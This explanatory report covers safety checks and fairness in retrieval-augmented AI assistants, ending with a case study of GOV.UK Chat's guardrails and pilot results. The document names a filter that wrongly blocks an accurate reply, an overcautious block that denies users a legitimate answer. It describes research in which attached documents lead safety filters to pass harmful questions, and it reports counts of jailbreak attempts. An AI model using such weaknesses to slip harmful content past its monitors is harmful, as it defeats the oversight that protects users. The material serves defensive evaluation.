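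A "valid" result covers only the concepts the operator has defined. If the landlord had moved 20 days ago, the refund claim would pass, and the tax advice and the phone number would be sent with it. In AWS's example, a student's claim that they may hand in homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note" can count as valid if the policy has no variable for fake notes. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* adds that the checks work only in US English and only on complete answers, so the assistant can't display its reply word by word. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, according to the paper, which may be fine for a letter about a benefit claim but is slow for a chat.

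### Where to check, and what to do next

An operator can run these checks on the question, the retrieved passages or the answer.

Checking the question first saves work, because the system doesn't need to search or write anything if someone asks how to forge a permit. But checking only the question would miss the landlord's case, where the question is harmless and the answer breaks the rules.

Checking passages can keep harmful or confidential text away from the model. Software can do much of the checking when a document enters the corpus, so users don't have to wait for it. But a filter may flag the pages of the council's fraud manual that investigators most need. Checking may also help only a little, as in the SafeSearch experiments, because a model can produce harmful text even without harmful documents.

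A check on the answer covers what the user would read, whatever caused the problem. But it runs after the answer is drafted, so any time it takes can keep the user waiting. OpenAI sometimes shows content immediately and runs its slower check in the background, intervening if needed. This is reasonable for a mildly rude reply, but not for harmful instructions that someone could copy before they are removed.

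An assistant can fix an answer that fails a check instead of blocking it. In the landlord's case, software could redact Priya's number and leave the rest, and AWS sells redaction of personal data in the same product as its logic checks. The refund sentence needs rewriting, because the landlord has to know that the deadline has passed. The model can rewrite it if it receives the rule that the draft broke. After three rounds of such feedback on policies from six businesses, the share of answers that Amazon's check approved rose from 9% to 46%. That rise is weaker evidence that the answers became more accurate, because the same check generated the feedback and scored the results. For the tax question, the assistant could use a standard sentence that points to the tax authority.

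Some questions need a person to answer them. NVIDIA's *Prevent LLM Hallucinations with the Cleanlab Trustworthy Language Model* describes a shop assistant whose answers get a trustworthiness score from 0 to 1. If an answer scores below 0.7, the system apologises and can transfer the customer to a member of staff. When a customer asked about returning nose rings, the model said no, but the shop's policy excluded only earrings from returns. The answer scored 0.58, so the system could transfer the customer to someone with authority to interpret the policy.

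In the same example, the check also blocked an accurate reply, which was less sensible. A customer asked for a phone number, and the assistant said it couldn't provide one. The policy document contained no number, but the reply scored 0.45 and the customer got the apology instead. Checks like this need to distinguish an honest abstention from an unsupported claim, or they will block the cautious replies that operators want.

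### What documents do to a filter's judgment

Many safety filters are themselves language models, so retrieved text could affect them as it affects the models they guard. This can happen unintentionally if a developer sends the filter the model's whole prompt, including the retrieved passages.

She and colleagues measured the effect with a flip rate:

flip rate = verdicts that change when documents are added / all cases tested

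Researchers tested three versions of Llama Guard and two general models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, with the same filtering prompt. The filters judged 6,795 harmful questions, alone and then with the five best-matching passages from Wikipedia. They also judged about 54,000 answers that eight models had written to those questions. For each answer, only the text around the question changed.

| | Filtering questions | Filtering answers |
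|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five filters | 3% to 24% | 5% to 15% |
| Flips from a right verdict to a wrong one | 72% | 64% of 150 that the researchers checked by hand |

The flip rate is easy to calculate because it needs no correct labels, but it counts improvements as well as damage, which is why the last row matters. Llama Guard 4 had the worst result on questions. It changed its verdict in 24% of cases, and about 90% of those changes were for the worse. So out of 100 harmful questions, roughly 22 that it had caught without documents got past it when documents were attached, and it newly caught about 2. Across the five filters, the share of harmful questions that got through rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points.

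A single document caused most of the effect. When checking answers, gpt-oss-20B had a flip rate of 12.4% with one document and 15.5% with eight, and the other filters' flip rates changed even less as documents were added. Randomly chosen documents also changed verdicts, so relevance explains only part of the problem. They caused fewer flips than relevant ones for three of the five filters on questions and four of the five on answers. Replacing the retriever with one based on embeddings lowered most flip rates, but many flips remained.

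The team also tried 1,569 harmless questions from collections of questions that filters often block by mistake. Verdicts on these questions flipped about 14% of the time. Most of the flips corrected a false positive, and only a third were for the worse. Encyclopedia text seems to make filters more likely to choose "safe", which reduces mistakes on harmless questions but increases them on harmful ones. The researchers suggest that filters associate informative prose with safe content, or that extra text makes them less certain and they default to "safe", but they tested neither explanation. The effect was much weaker for answers, where 46.5% of the 200 flips that the team checked went from safe to unsafe.

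Two attempted remedies helped little. Having gpt-oss-120B reason for longer lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 points on answers. The smaller gpt-oss model hit its length limit while reasoning and gave no verdict in about a fifth of cases. Telling the filters to ignore retrieved passages reduced flips on answers for all five filters and on questions for three, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining flips on questions changed the verdict for the worse.

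The study tested five filters on one corpus and measured the correctness of answers on a small sample. It did not test gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released that same month. The exact percentages may not apply to newer filters, but an operator can repeat the test with only a few thousand questions and no labelling.

### Which checks need the documents

These results suggest that the safety filter should receive the user's question and the draft answer, but not the retrieved passages. The support check should receive the passages because it has to compare the answer with them. This design is an inference, since She et al. did not build complete systems with and without passages in the filter's input and count the harmful answers that reached users.

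The inference has exceptions. If a user writes "Explain the third passage in simpler words", a filter can't judge the request from the question alone, so any harmful content has to be caught by the check on the answer. Hiding the documents also removes context that helps the filter recognise harmless questions, so the council may block more people who ask how to report a forged permit. A policy may also refer to sources, and a rule such as "quote charges only from the current price list" is impossible to check without knowing where the charge came from.

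When a filter needs to assess passages, the system can send each one separately, labelled as a document and not as part of the user's message. This keeps a harmless page from changing the verdict on a harmful question, but it is not yet known whether separate checks also make verdicts more stable.

The stronger reason for separating the two checks is that retrieved pages can also make the answering model more willing to help with harmful requests. If the filter receives the same pages, the text that led the model to write a harmful answer may also lead the filter to approve it, so both protections could fail on the same question.

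### For and against a separate filter

The main argument for a separate filter is that operators can change it without changing the model. If residents find a new way to ask about forging permits, the council can update or replace the filter within days, even if it doesn't own the model. It can also use a strict filter for the public and a looser one for fraud investigators with the same model, which it couldn't do if the refusals were trained into the model.

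However, a filter is often a smaller language model with similar weaknesses and less information about the situation. It usually doesn't know who is asking or why, and it adds delay and false positives. Having a filter may also make an operator less careful about the underlying model.

She and colleagues found that a filter's flip rate depended on which model had written the answers. With answers from Gemma-7B, Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 were at their most stable, while gpt-oss-20B was at its least stable. Stability also depended on whether the filter was checking questions or answers, since gpt-oss-20B was the second most stable of the five filters on questions and the least stable on answers. If the council switches to a new model, it should therefore test its existing filter again on the new model's answers.

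## Does retrieval make answers less fair, and what corrects it?

An answer can pass a safety filter, a policy check and a support check and still be unfair. If the council's assistant leaves out the refund deadline only for residents who write in Polish, none of these checks will detect it, because each sentence in the answer is harmless, within the rules and supported by the refund page.

Unfairness in a RAG system takes at least four forms, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others:

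| Problem | Example at the council | What a tester measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped content | The assistant assumes that an older resident can't manage the online form | How often the model agrees with a stereotype |
| Different treatment | A resident who mentions being gay gets a different answer about the same permit | How often the answer changes when only the person's group changes |
| Worse answers for some people | Questions in Polish get less accurate answers | The gap in accuracy between groups |
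| Unequal exposure | Four local charities collect old furniture, and the assistant always names the same two | How often each source reaches the model or the answer |

Researchers have mostly tested one of these at a time, which partly explains why they disagree about whether retrieval helps or harms.

### Agreeing with stereotypes

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, took 1,000 sentences that express a stereotype about race, gender, age or one of six other characteristics. They asked seven models whether they agreed with each sentence, with and without three retrieved passages, and calculated

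agreement rate = stereotypes the model agrees with / stereotypes tested

The table gives the results when the system searched web pages, either by matching keywords or by comparing embeddings:

| Model | No retrieval | Keyword search | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3% | 40.7% | 57.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5% | 37.4% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9% | 15.2% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9% | 3.3% | 4.7% |
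| GPT-4o mini | 29.8% | 22.7% | 22.6% |
| GLM-4-Flash | 13.2% | 3.6% | 5.7% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The team concludes that retrieval makes models of up to about 8 billion parameters less fair and larger ones fairer. The best evidence is the pair of Llama 3 models, which agreed equally often without retrieval but moved in opposite directions when it was added. GPT-4o mini is weaker evidence about the effect of size, because OpenAI has not published how large it is.

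The team also concludes that the choice of retriever matters little, but its own results for small models seem to conflict with this. Llama 3.2 1B agreed with 16.7% of stereotypes when given Wikipedia passages found by keyword search, and 43.1% when the passages were found by embedding search. Some of the rise may come from a very small model answering "yes" more often when given more text, rather than from prejudice. Asking it about harmless sentences as well would test this.

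An earlier study, *No Free Lunch* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2024), found harm in larger models too. It tested two Llama models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with document collections containing 0% to 100% biased examples. A collection with 20% biased examples was enough to produce biased answers. Removing the biased examples about one subject did not reliably keep answers about that subject fair. GPT-4o became less fair about race when the collection had fair examples about race but biased ones about nationality, sexual orientation or gender identity. GPT-4o mini showed a different pattern, so the individual links between subjects may be partly due to chance.

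Even when the collection contained no biased examples, retrieval made all four models less fair at predicting students' reading scores, and it made the GPT models less fair on questions about age, gender and socioeconomic status. Hu and colleagues attribute this to greater confidence, because models given documents chose "I do not know" less often. In an invented question of the type they used, an older clerk and a younger clerk are at a desk, and the model is asked who had trouble with the computer. The text doesn't say, so the fair answer is "I do not know", but a model that picks someone will probably pick the older clerk. The unbiased documents came from similar questions whose text did give the answer, so they may have made the models more likely to choose a definite answer.

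### Refusals can hide a bias

If a model starts answering questions that it used to decline, its fairness score can get worse even though its answers have become more balanced. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, provide data that show this. They wrote 200 neutral political questions, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to choose from, and calculated

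bias score = (right-leaning choices − left-leaning choices) / all questions

A refusal adds nothing to either side. Mistral 7B scored −0.225 without retrieval and −0.365 with five documents from a politically balanced collection, so retrieval seems to have pushed it further left. But it refused 65.5% of the questions without retrieval and only 4.5% with it. Dividing each score by the share of questions answered gives

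without retrieval: −0.225 / 0.345 = −0.65

with retrieval: −0.365 / 0.955 = −0.38

When Mistral did answer, it was much less one-sided if given the documents. Its users would still read more left-leaning answers in total because they would get more answers. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend reading the score together with the share of questions answered. The same caution applies to *No Free Lunch*. Hu and colleagues suspect that the Llama models looked fairer than the GPT models on some tests because they refused more and often misunderstood the question, much as poor reading made Gemma-7B look safe.

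### Changing only the person

The test for different treatment, in which only a detail about the person varies, yields a simple rate:

change rate = variants that change the result / variants tested

If the council adds 20 such details to the refund question and three of them change the answer, the rate is 15%. Some changes may be justified, such as when the detail is a disabled person's permit, so someone has to read the three answers.

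In *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025) applied this to the retriever as well as the finished answer. They added each of 21 terms for race, gender, sexual orientation or age to each of 100 short texts, which made 2,100 pairs. For each pair, the system retrieved four comments from a large collection of online comments, some toxic, and a model then judged whether the original text was positive, negative or neutral.

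In 599 of the 2,100 pairs (28.5%), the number of toxic comments among the four changed. The final judgment changed in 18.0% of pairs for Mistral 7B, 30.2% for Llama 3.2 3B and 33.0% for a version of Llama 3.1 8B. Mistral's judgment evidently stayed the same despite some of the changes in its input.

Terms for race accounted for 47% of the retrieval changes, followed by sexual orientation with 29%, gender with 13% and age with 8%. The team concludes that race has the strongest effect, but these shares depend on how many terms each category had. If 10 of the 21 terms were about race, race would account for roughly 47% of the changes even if all the terms were equally disruptive. The rate of changes for each category would show whether race has the strongest effect.

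The 28.5% also needs a baseline. Any added words alter a question's embedding, so a neutral detail such as "a left-handed person" might change the retrieved comments nearly as often. A collection of online comments is also an extreme case, because toxic comments often mention the groups named in the test. Retrieval from the council's pages about parking should be far less sensitive to mentions of a group. Council staff could check this quickly by comparing the pages retrieved for each variant of a question, since no model has to write an answer.

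### Who gains most from retrieval?

Retrieval can help everyone and still widen the gap between groups. For each group g, let

gain(g) = accuracy with retrieval − accuracy without it

Suppose the council's model alone correctly answers 70% of questions in English and 60% of those in Polish. With retrieval, the figures rise to 90% and 70%. Accuracy improves in both languages, but the gap between them doubles from 10 points to 20.

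*Who Benefits from RAG?* (Dehghan and McDonald, 2026) proposes that a fair system should give all groups equal gains and equal accuracy. A system can do both only if the model was equally accurate for every group before retrieval. In the council's case, equal gains would preserve the original gap, and closing it would require a larger gain for Polish. An operator has to choose between the two, and equal accuracy is closer to what residents would care about.

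The two researchers, at the University of Glasgow, had Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B write short Wikipedia articles from titles, and titles from articles. They grouped the subjects by popularity, historical period, age of the article and first letter, and scored each text by its overlap with the real one. On articles about cities, retrieval raised Llama's average score from 21.8 to between 28.4 and 29.0, depending on the retriever, but it also increased the differences between groups compared with the model alone.

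This could happen, for example, when a user requests an article on population trends in the rural counties of the Great Plains. Most demographic research covers larger places, so the retriever may find little about rural counties, or the model may rely on the studies of cities among its results. Giving the model more documents from a neglected group does not reliably fix the problem, because having more documents from a group was sometimes associated with better answers about that group and sometimes with worse ones.

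Each subject area had only 144 to 245 queries, spread over four groups, so some of the gaps may be due to chance. The groups also describe topics, not users, so the results don't show how Polish speakers would fare. The council could translate its test questions into Polish and count separately how often the retriever finds the right page and how often the model then answers correctly, since a better model won't help if the retriever fails.

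### Whose pages reach the model

A resident asks who will collect an old sofa. Four charities do, and their pages are equally useful, but the system passes only two pages to the model. If the pages' retrieval scores differ even slightly, the system picks the same two charities every time. Kim and Diaz (2024), in *Towards Fair RAG*, point out that the others can lose readers, reputation or money as a result, for example if an AI company pays publishers whose pages it uses.

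A page's exposure is the share of repeated searches in which it reaches the model. One measure of inequality adds up the squares:

disparity = Σ exposure(d)²

The fixed ranking gives a sum of 1² + 1² + 0² + 0² = 2. If each charity's page reached the model half the time, the sum would be 4 × 0.5² = 1, the lowest possible value for two places and four pages.

Retrieval can also give unequal exposure to the people described in the documents. Zhao and colleagues asked 220 questions, such as which philosopher's work had impact, and each offered a man and a woman who both fitted. Without retrieval, Llama 3.1 8B chose the man about 54% of the time. The team then added a collection of biographies, about 75% of which were of men. Retrieval amplified that imbalance. The top search result was about a man 90% of the time, and the model chose men just as often when it received only that result.

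Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?*, looked for the component responsible. They asked which of two Wikipedia subjects was relevant to a topic, one a woman and the other a man, with "both" and "neither" among the options. There were 4,800 questions for each combination of relevant and irrelevant subjects. Where both were relevant, all three positive answers counted as correct, and the team measured

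group disparity = share of correct answers naming only the woman − share naming only the man

A plain RAG system slightly favoured men, by 2.2 percentage points (24.2% against 22.0% for women). Without retrieval the gap was 1.5 points, so retrieval added only 0.7. Retrieval did more damage when neither subject was relevant: correct answers fell from 51.9% to 21.6%, and a preference for women grew from 6.5 points to 16.9. In a parallel test of geography, retrieval reduced the imbalance, from 11.9 points in favour of non-Europeans to 2.9 points in favour of Europeans.

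The choice of retriever affected fairness most. A keyword search favoured women, a small embedding model was nearly balanced, and a larger model from the same family favoured men because it ranked the right documents about women lower. Compressing the passages or letting the system decide whether to search made little difference. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter language model with a 70-billion-parameter one left accuracy about the same but shifted the preference towards men. An operator who upgrades a retriever should repeat the fairness tests, even if the new one finds more of the right pages.

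The order of the documents also affects fairness. When the team supplied the correct document for each person and put the man's first, the disparity was −13.3 points. With the woman's first, it was −0.9 points, and accuracy was almost identical at 96.8% against 96.4%. This experiment suggests that accuracy and fairness are often unrelated, whereas Wu and colleagues describe a trade-off between them because the most accurate methods were not the fairest.

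They also found that retrieving five documents instead of one made the results more balanced, while Zhang and colleagues found that more documents made Llama 3 8B agree with stereotypes more often. Both findings can be true, because a set of five documents can include both women and men but is also more likely to include a passage that encourages a stereotype.

### Do larger models solve the problem?

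Most of these experiments used small models. The two from 2026, for example, used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The largest models tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, date from 2024. Whether a result applies to current large models depends on what caused it.

Open agreement with a stereotype is the problem least likely to carry over to newer models. Llama 3 70B and GLM-4-Plus rarely agreed with one even without retrieval, and retrieval reduced the rate further. Newer models may well still be reluctant to say "I do not know", since neither size nor release date predicted how well a model abstained in the Minecraft test. GPT-4o mini became fairer with retrieval in one study and less fair in the other, probably because rejecting an insult is easier than noticing that a text leaves a question open.

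Unequal exposure should carry over almost fully, because the retriever picks the pages before the model reads anything. A model that runs its own searches could look for more charities, but it could also get the same two pages again.

### Sharing the places at random

Kim and Diaz's remedy is to replace the fixed ranking with a lottery weighted by relevance. The system rescales the retriever's scores to between 1 and 2 and fills the places one at a time. The chance that page d gets the next place is

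P(d) = exp(s_d^α) / Σ exp(s_j^α)

where s_d is the page's score, the sum runs over all the pages not yet chosen, and α controls the amount of chance. Take two charities with scores of 2.0 and 1.9. With α = 1, the higher-scoring page is only 1.1 times as likely as the other to get the next place. With α = 4 it is about 19 times as likely, and with α = 8 the ranking is practically fixed.

The researchers tested 12 systems, each combining a retriever and a model, on seven tasks, drawing 100 rankings per question. Mild randomisation did not lower quality on average. In a text-generation task based on news articles, all 12 systems did at least as well with mild randomisation as with the fixed ranking, and so did 8 of 12 in a classification task based on academic papers. Most of the gains were not statistically significant. Near-random rankings clearly lowered quality, reducing every system's score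 in the news task by between 0.05 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Mild randomisation may help because a fixed ranking can give the model the same distracting page every time. But the tests used older models from the Flan family and tasks that suited the method unusually well. In the news task, 31% of the documents were useful, so a random pick often did no harm. When only the refund page answers a question, randomising can only make the answer worse, so the council should randomise for the sofa question but not for the refund question.

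Giving documents equal places in the rankings doesn't guarantee that models will use them equally, either. As the rankings became fairer, the models drew on fewer of the documents they received, and when only a few of those were useful, the models concentrated on them. A lottery also gives two neighbours different answers to the same question, which some residents would consider unfair. Listing all four charities avoids the problem when there is room.

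### Retraining the retriever or filtering its results

Zhang and colleagues propose two remedies for stereotyped answers, called FairFT and FairFilter.

FairFT retrains the retriever without changing the language model. For each training question, it retrieves 20 documents and measures how likely the model is to give the fair answer with each one in its prompt. It converts these probabilities into target weights, converts the retriever's similarity scores into weights in the same way, and adjusts the retriever to bring its weights closer to the targets.

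Suppose document A gives the model an 80% chance of answering fairly and has a similarity score of 0.6, while document B gives it a 50% chance and has a score of 0.7. Each number is divided by 0.1, the value the team used, then exponentiated, and each pair is scaled to total 100%. The chances of a fair answer become target weights of 95% for A and 5% for B, and the similarity scores become retriever weights of 27% and 73%. Training therefore pushes the retriever towards A.

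FairFilter needs no training. The model reads each retrieved document and rejects any it judges could bias the answer. It then rechecks the rejected documents and restores any that are critical for answering the question.

The table shows the results with web pages and embedding search. The first figure in each cell is the rate of agreement with stereotypes, and the second is the share of factual questions answered correctly on a separate test.

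| Model | Retrieval alone | With FairFT | With FairFilter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57.1% / 11.9% | 24.2% / 11.8% | 4.4% / 11.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.6% / 19.7% | 38.6% / 19.5% | 42.6% / 19.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.0% / 21.4% | 24.7% / 21.5% | 4.2% / 21.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.6% / 31.0% | 23.3% / 31.2% | 25.6% / 31.2% |

FairFilter worked very well for the two Llama models but made results worse for the others. It relies on each model to spot the documents that would mislead it, and Mistral may be poor at this. FairFT made a large difference only to the smallest model. The retriever trained for that model worked slightly better for the other two small models than their own retrievers did, lowering the rates to 37.5% for Mistral and 22.0% for Llama 3 8B. The same retriever did not help GPT-4o mini.

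Neither method reduced accuracy much here, though the 1-billion-parameter model lost more with keyword search, where FairFilter lowered its accuracy from 16.9% to 14.2%. A simpler option, from *No Free Lunch*, is to have another model summarise the passages first. Of the add-ons that Hu and colleagues tried on GPT models, this reduced toxic output the most, while reranking by relevance had almost no effect.

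### Choosing documents by their predicted effect

The method from Zhao and colleagues, called FARO, tries to predict how a set of documents will tilt the answers and picks a set that keeps them balanced. It starts with documents that carry a group label, for instance −1 for a biography of a man and +1 for one of a woman. The team ran each model many times with different mixes of the two groups at each place in the prompt, and found that a simple sum predicted the results quite well:

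predicted bias = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + b

E₁ is the average label of the documents in first place, w₁ is how strongly the model responds to that place, and b is the model's own leaning.

With invented weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and a leaning of −0.1, a system that always retrieved two men would score −0.5 − 0.3 − 0.1 = −0.9. For the score to be zero, the weighted labels must sum to +0.1 on average. One solution is to put a woman first 60% of the time, which makes E₁ 0.2, and to split second place evenly between men and women.

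For each question, FARO then takes the 20 most relevant documents, adds or subtracts a correction that depends on each document's group and place, and finds the best arrangement. It repeats this for 81 correction strengths and keeps the most relevant result whose predicted bias is between −0.1 and 0.1.

These are the measured results with five documents. Relevance is 100% if the system uses the five most relevant candidates and 0% if it uses the five least relevant.

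| Model | Political bias, before → after | Relevance | Gender bias, before → after | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.25 → 0.04 | 99.9% | −0.66 → −0.13 | 98.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.14 → −0.13 | 100% | −0.42 → −0.25 | 97.2% |
| Mistral 7B | −0.37 → 0.08 | 89.3% | −0.50 → −0.15 | 91.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.42 → −0.04 | 87.7% | −0.48 → −0.09 | 95.3% |

Across all settings, including those with two or three documents, the measured bias fell within the target range in 17 of 24 cases. Gemma was the hardest to correct, perhaps because it often refused to answer.

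The selection takes less than half a second for about 200 questions. Learning the weights takes much more computation. With five places and three possible mixes at each, it required 3⁵ = 243 runs of the whole question set for each model, or 48,600 answers to the political questions alone. An operator would have to repeat those runs after changing the model. Someone must also label the documents, and the method allows only two groups.

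A larger gap in the evidence is that the study could not measure whether balancing the documents made answers less accurate, because its questions had no right answer. Relevance is only a rough guide to accuracy, since a small drop in relevance could mean losing the one page needed to answer correctly. Zhao and colleagues say clearly that equal numbers are a target for their test questions, not for questions in general.

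### When a faithful answer is unfair

Suppose the council's corpus includes old staff guidance that older residents usually need a relative's help with online forms. A woman mentions that she is 74 and asks how to claim her refund. The assistant suggests that she ask a relative and links to the guidance. A support check would pass this answer because the guidance supports it, but the answer is still unfair to her, even if the guidance was true of most residents her age when it was written.

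Better retrieval makes this worse, since the guide is highly relevant to her question. Unlike the outdated £10 charge, it can't be proved wrong by checking a price list. People disagree about what the system should do.

One view is that the system should correct for its sources, because the council is responsible for what its assistant tells people and the woman can't see that the advice rests on one old guide. Supporters can also argue that leaving the sources alone isn't neutral. In the test with biographies, the ordinary ranking exaggerated the imbalance in the collection, so a design decision had already skewed the answers.

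The opposing view is that the system should report what its sources contain and let readers judge. A historian who asks what the council used to tell staff about older residents needs the actual advice. If software quietly changes or drops it, the link no longer helps the reader check the answer. Corrections can also go too far. Hu and colleagues mention that Google's Gemini was criticized for overrepresenting people of color in generated images, which they describe as an overcorrection. A model that second-guesses documents can also be wrong about them. When Claude Sonnet reasoned first, it misreported many correct documents.

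An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how hard it is to decide which documents are biased. The test sentence linked a woman's race to her love of soul food. The system retrieved a page tracing soul food to the cooking of enslaved people, and the model agreed with the sentence, reasoning that someone who loves the food is probably black. FairFilter removed the page, and the model then rejected the stereotype. But a history of soul food is not prejudiced, and it was the model that made the inference about the woman. The same page would be the best source available for a question about where soul food comes from. FairFT replaced the soul food page with one on racial bias in crime reporting, which helped the model recognise the stereotype but contained nothing about food.

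A workable compromise is to correct which documents the system selects and how it applies them to the user, but never to alter the contents of a cited document. The council can remove the guide from the public assistant's corpus and keep it in an archive for researchers. If several pages are equally useful, the council can vary which ones the model receives. It should not balance anything when a question is about numbers, such as how many of the town's mayors were women, because the true count may be very unequal.

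The council can test this with two questions. If someone asks what the old guide advised about older residents, an assistant with access to the archive should quote the advice and attribute it to the guide. If a 74-year-old asks how to claim a refund, the assistant should give the same instructions it gives everyone else.

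## What do these controls cost in a running service?

A public service runs many checks on every question, such as filtering passages and blocking drafts, while somebody waits for the reply. Each check can also turn away a person who asked something reasonable. The delay and the wrongly refused questions look minor when researchers test one check alone. GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers from the UK government's published guidance, is an unusually clear example of these problems because its builders have published many of their design decisions. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, released it quietly in the GOV.UK phone app in March 2026 and launched it officially in May.

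### From question to answer in GOV.UK Chat

Suppose someone has received £5,000 in bank interest and asks whether they need to file a tax return.

GDS decided in advance most of what the assistant can use. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages. According to an October 2025 record from DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, software removes whole types of document that are likely to contain personal data, along with content that doesn't suit a chatbot. About 100,000 pages remain. The filter is crude because it checks a document's labels and not its text, but it is quick and easy to audit. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) notes that the corpus also leaves out the manuals of HMRC, the tax authority. The assistant therefore lacks much of the detail on unusual tax cases.

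The software splits the remaining pages into roughly 700,000 passages. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the model receives each passage with a description of its page and the headings above it. When an editor changes a page, the publishing system sends the new version to the search index. *Pilot Technical Architecture* (2024) reports that the designers preferred this to a data import that could run several days behind. With a similar feed, the council's assistant would have the new £15 charge soon after somebody corrected the page.

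When the question about bank interest arrives, fixed rules search it for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and reject it if they find one. Any run of 16 digits counts as a card number, so a question containing a harmless 16-digit reference number would be rejected too. A language model then checks whether the user is attempting a jailbreak, which means tricking the system into a reply that its operator forbids.

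The next step is question routing, in which a model decides whether the message is a greeting, a request for advice, a question that GOV.UK guidance can answer or something else, and picks how to respond. The question about the tax return goes to the search. "Should I move my savings into my wife's name?" would count as a request for advice, which the assistant does not give. If a message is ambiguous, the assistant can ask what the user means.

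The retriever ranks passages by meaning and adjusts the ranking to favour some document types and more current pages. One of Anthropic's Claude models writes the answer, with instructions to use only the retrieved guidance and to cite it. The model can give a partial answer if the guidance covers only part of the question. According to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, another model call then checks the draft against numbered rules on matters such as personal data, illegal activity and political rhetoric. The user sees the answer only if it passes.

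One answer therefore takes at least four calls to a language model, and only one of them writes what the user reads.

### One guardrail call or several

GDS added the check on drafts after testers who tried to provoke bad answers found problems that the team didn't think better instructions could fix. *Output guardrails* (2024), the team's record of the decision, compares three designs. A separate model call for each rule would show which rule a draft had broken, and each call could use a different model, but this would use more tokens, cost more and take longer. A single call with all the rules in one prompt would be cheaper and faster, but a complicated prompt might fail more often. Training a model for the task would need a large set of examples, and retraining whenever the rules changed.

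The team chose the single call because it had done well in tests and a public pilot was approaching. The checker now lists the numbers of the rules a failed draft broke, such as "3, 4", which recovers some of the clarity of separate calls.

Running separate calls at the same time avoids some of the added delay. If each check takes 1.5 seconds, six in a row take 9 seconds, but six at once take about as long as the slowest one. Separate calls still cost more, since each has to process the answer again. The SafePyramid test of written policies showed that accuracy depends on the rules. A short list of plain prohibitions suits a single call, while the council's ban on tax advice, with its exception for council tax discounts, might be better checked in its own call.

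The record also shows that the team worried more about wrongly blocking good answers, which would make the service less useful, than about missing inappropriate ones, which was acceptable in a closed pilot. That priority makes sense with a few invited testers. Once anyone can use the assistant, a missed inappropriate answer can do much more damage, so an operator has reason to make the check stricter and accept that it will block more good answers.

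### What the pilots measured

The Government Digital Service ran a web pilot of GOV.UK Chat in which 10,136 users asked 23,838 questions, then gave an app version to 641 people, who asked 2,670 more. Its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that answer accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest.

Subject experts and automated tools graded the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards for published GOV.UK content. Many of the inaccurate answers covered only part of the question. This standard is stricter than checking only whether the main fact is right, so the 90% isn't comparable with the 91% that Oumi found for Google's overviews. GDS changed the models and much else between the two benchmarks, so the improvement doesn't show how much any single control contributed.

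The assistant answered 88% of questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to the questions it answered, 1,000 in-scope questions would produce about 792 accurate answers and 88 inaccurate or incomplete ones, and 120 would go unanswered. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports that some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and that officials believe the assistant could deal with up to half of them. At the pilot's rates, 50,000 questions a day would produce about 4,400 flawed answers and leave 6,000 questions unanswered. Callers may well ask harder questions than the pilot's users did, and call-centre staff make mistakes too.

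Answers took 10.7 seconds on average. Users found this acceptable but were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster replies. Some of the delay comes from the model rather than the checks. GDS found the latest models more capable but slower than earlier versions, and chose accuracy over speed.

Across both pilots, GDS counted 508 attempts to jailbreak the assistant, about one for every 52 questions, and reports that its guardrails stopped all of them. If those attempts were a random sample of what attackers will try, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (3 divided by 508, a standard approximation for an event not yet observed). Attackers also learn from one another, and the count may miss jailbreaks that the system failed to recognise. According to DSIT, the government's AI Security Institute also tested the assistant and found it resilient, but warned that nobody could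 guarantee that every attempt would fail.

### After the launch

By mid-May, more than 7,800 people had asked GOV.UK Chat over 15,000 questions in the GOV.UK app. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports "the same level of performance" as in the recent pilot but gives no percentages. In August, GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still described the assistant as experimental and gave no newer accuracy figure.

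Outside tests have been small and mostly about tax. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes free tax guidance, asked the question about £5,000 in bank interest. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the assistant correctly explained that the threshold for savings income is £10,000 and that other factors might still require a return. But when LITRG asked about giving a house to a sister, the assistant said no capital gains tax would be due. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver could owe a lot of tax.

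Another answer was misleading because of its order. LITRG asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay a winter heating payment. The answer began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." That is right if the pension is the person's only income, but the charge depends on whether their total income exceeds £35,000. The suggestion to check total income came further down, where a hurried reader might miss it.

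LITRG concluded that accuracy on its tax questions was lower than 90%, though it gave no percentage and acknowledged that its sample was much smaller than the government's. Horton (2026), in *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot*, cites a report in The Times that the tax expert Dan Neidle received misleading answers about childcare and capital gains tax. These tests were designed to find weaknesses, so they can't establish an overall error rate. But tax was among the most popular subjects after the soft launch, and an average across all topics could hide lower accuracy on tax.

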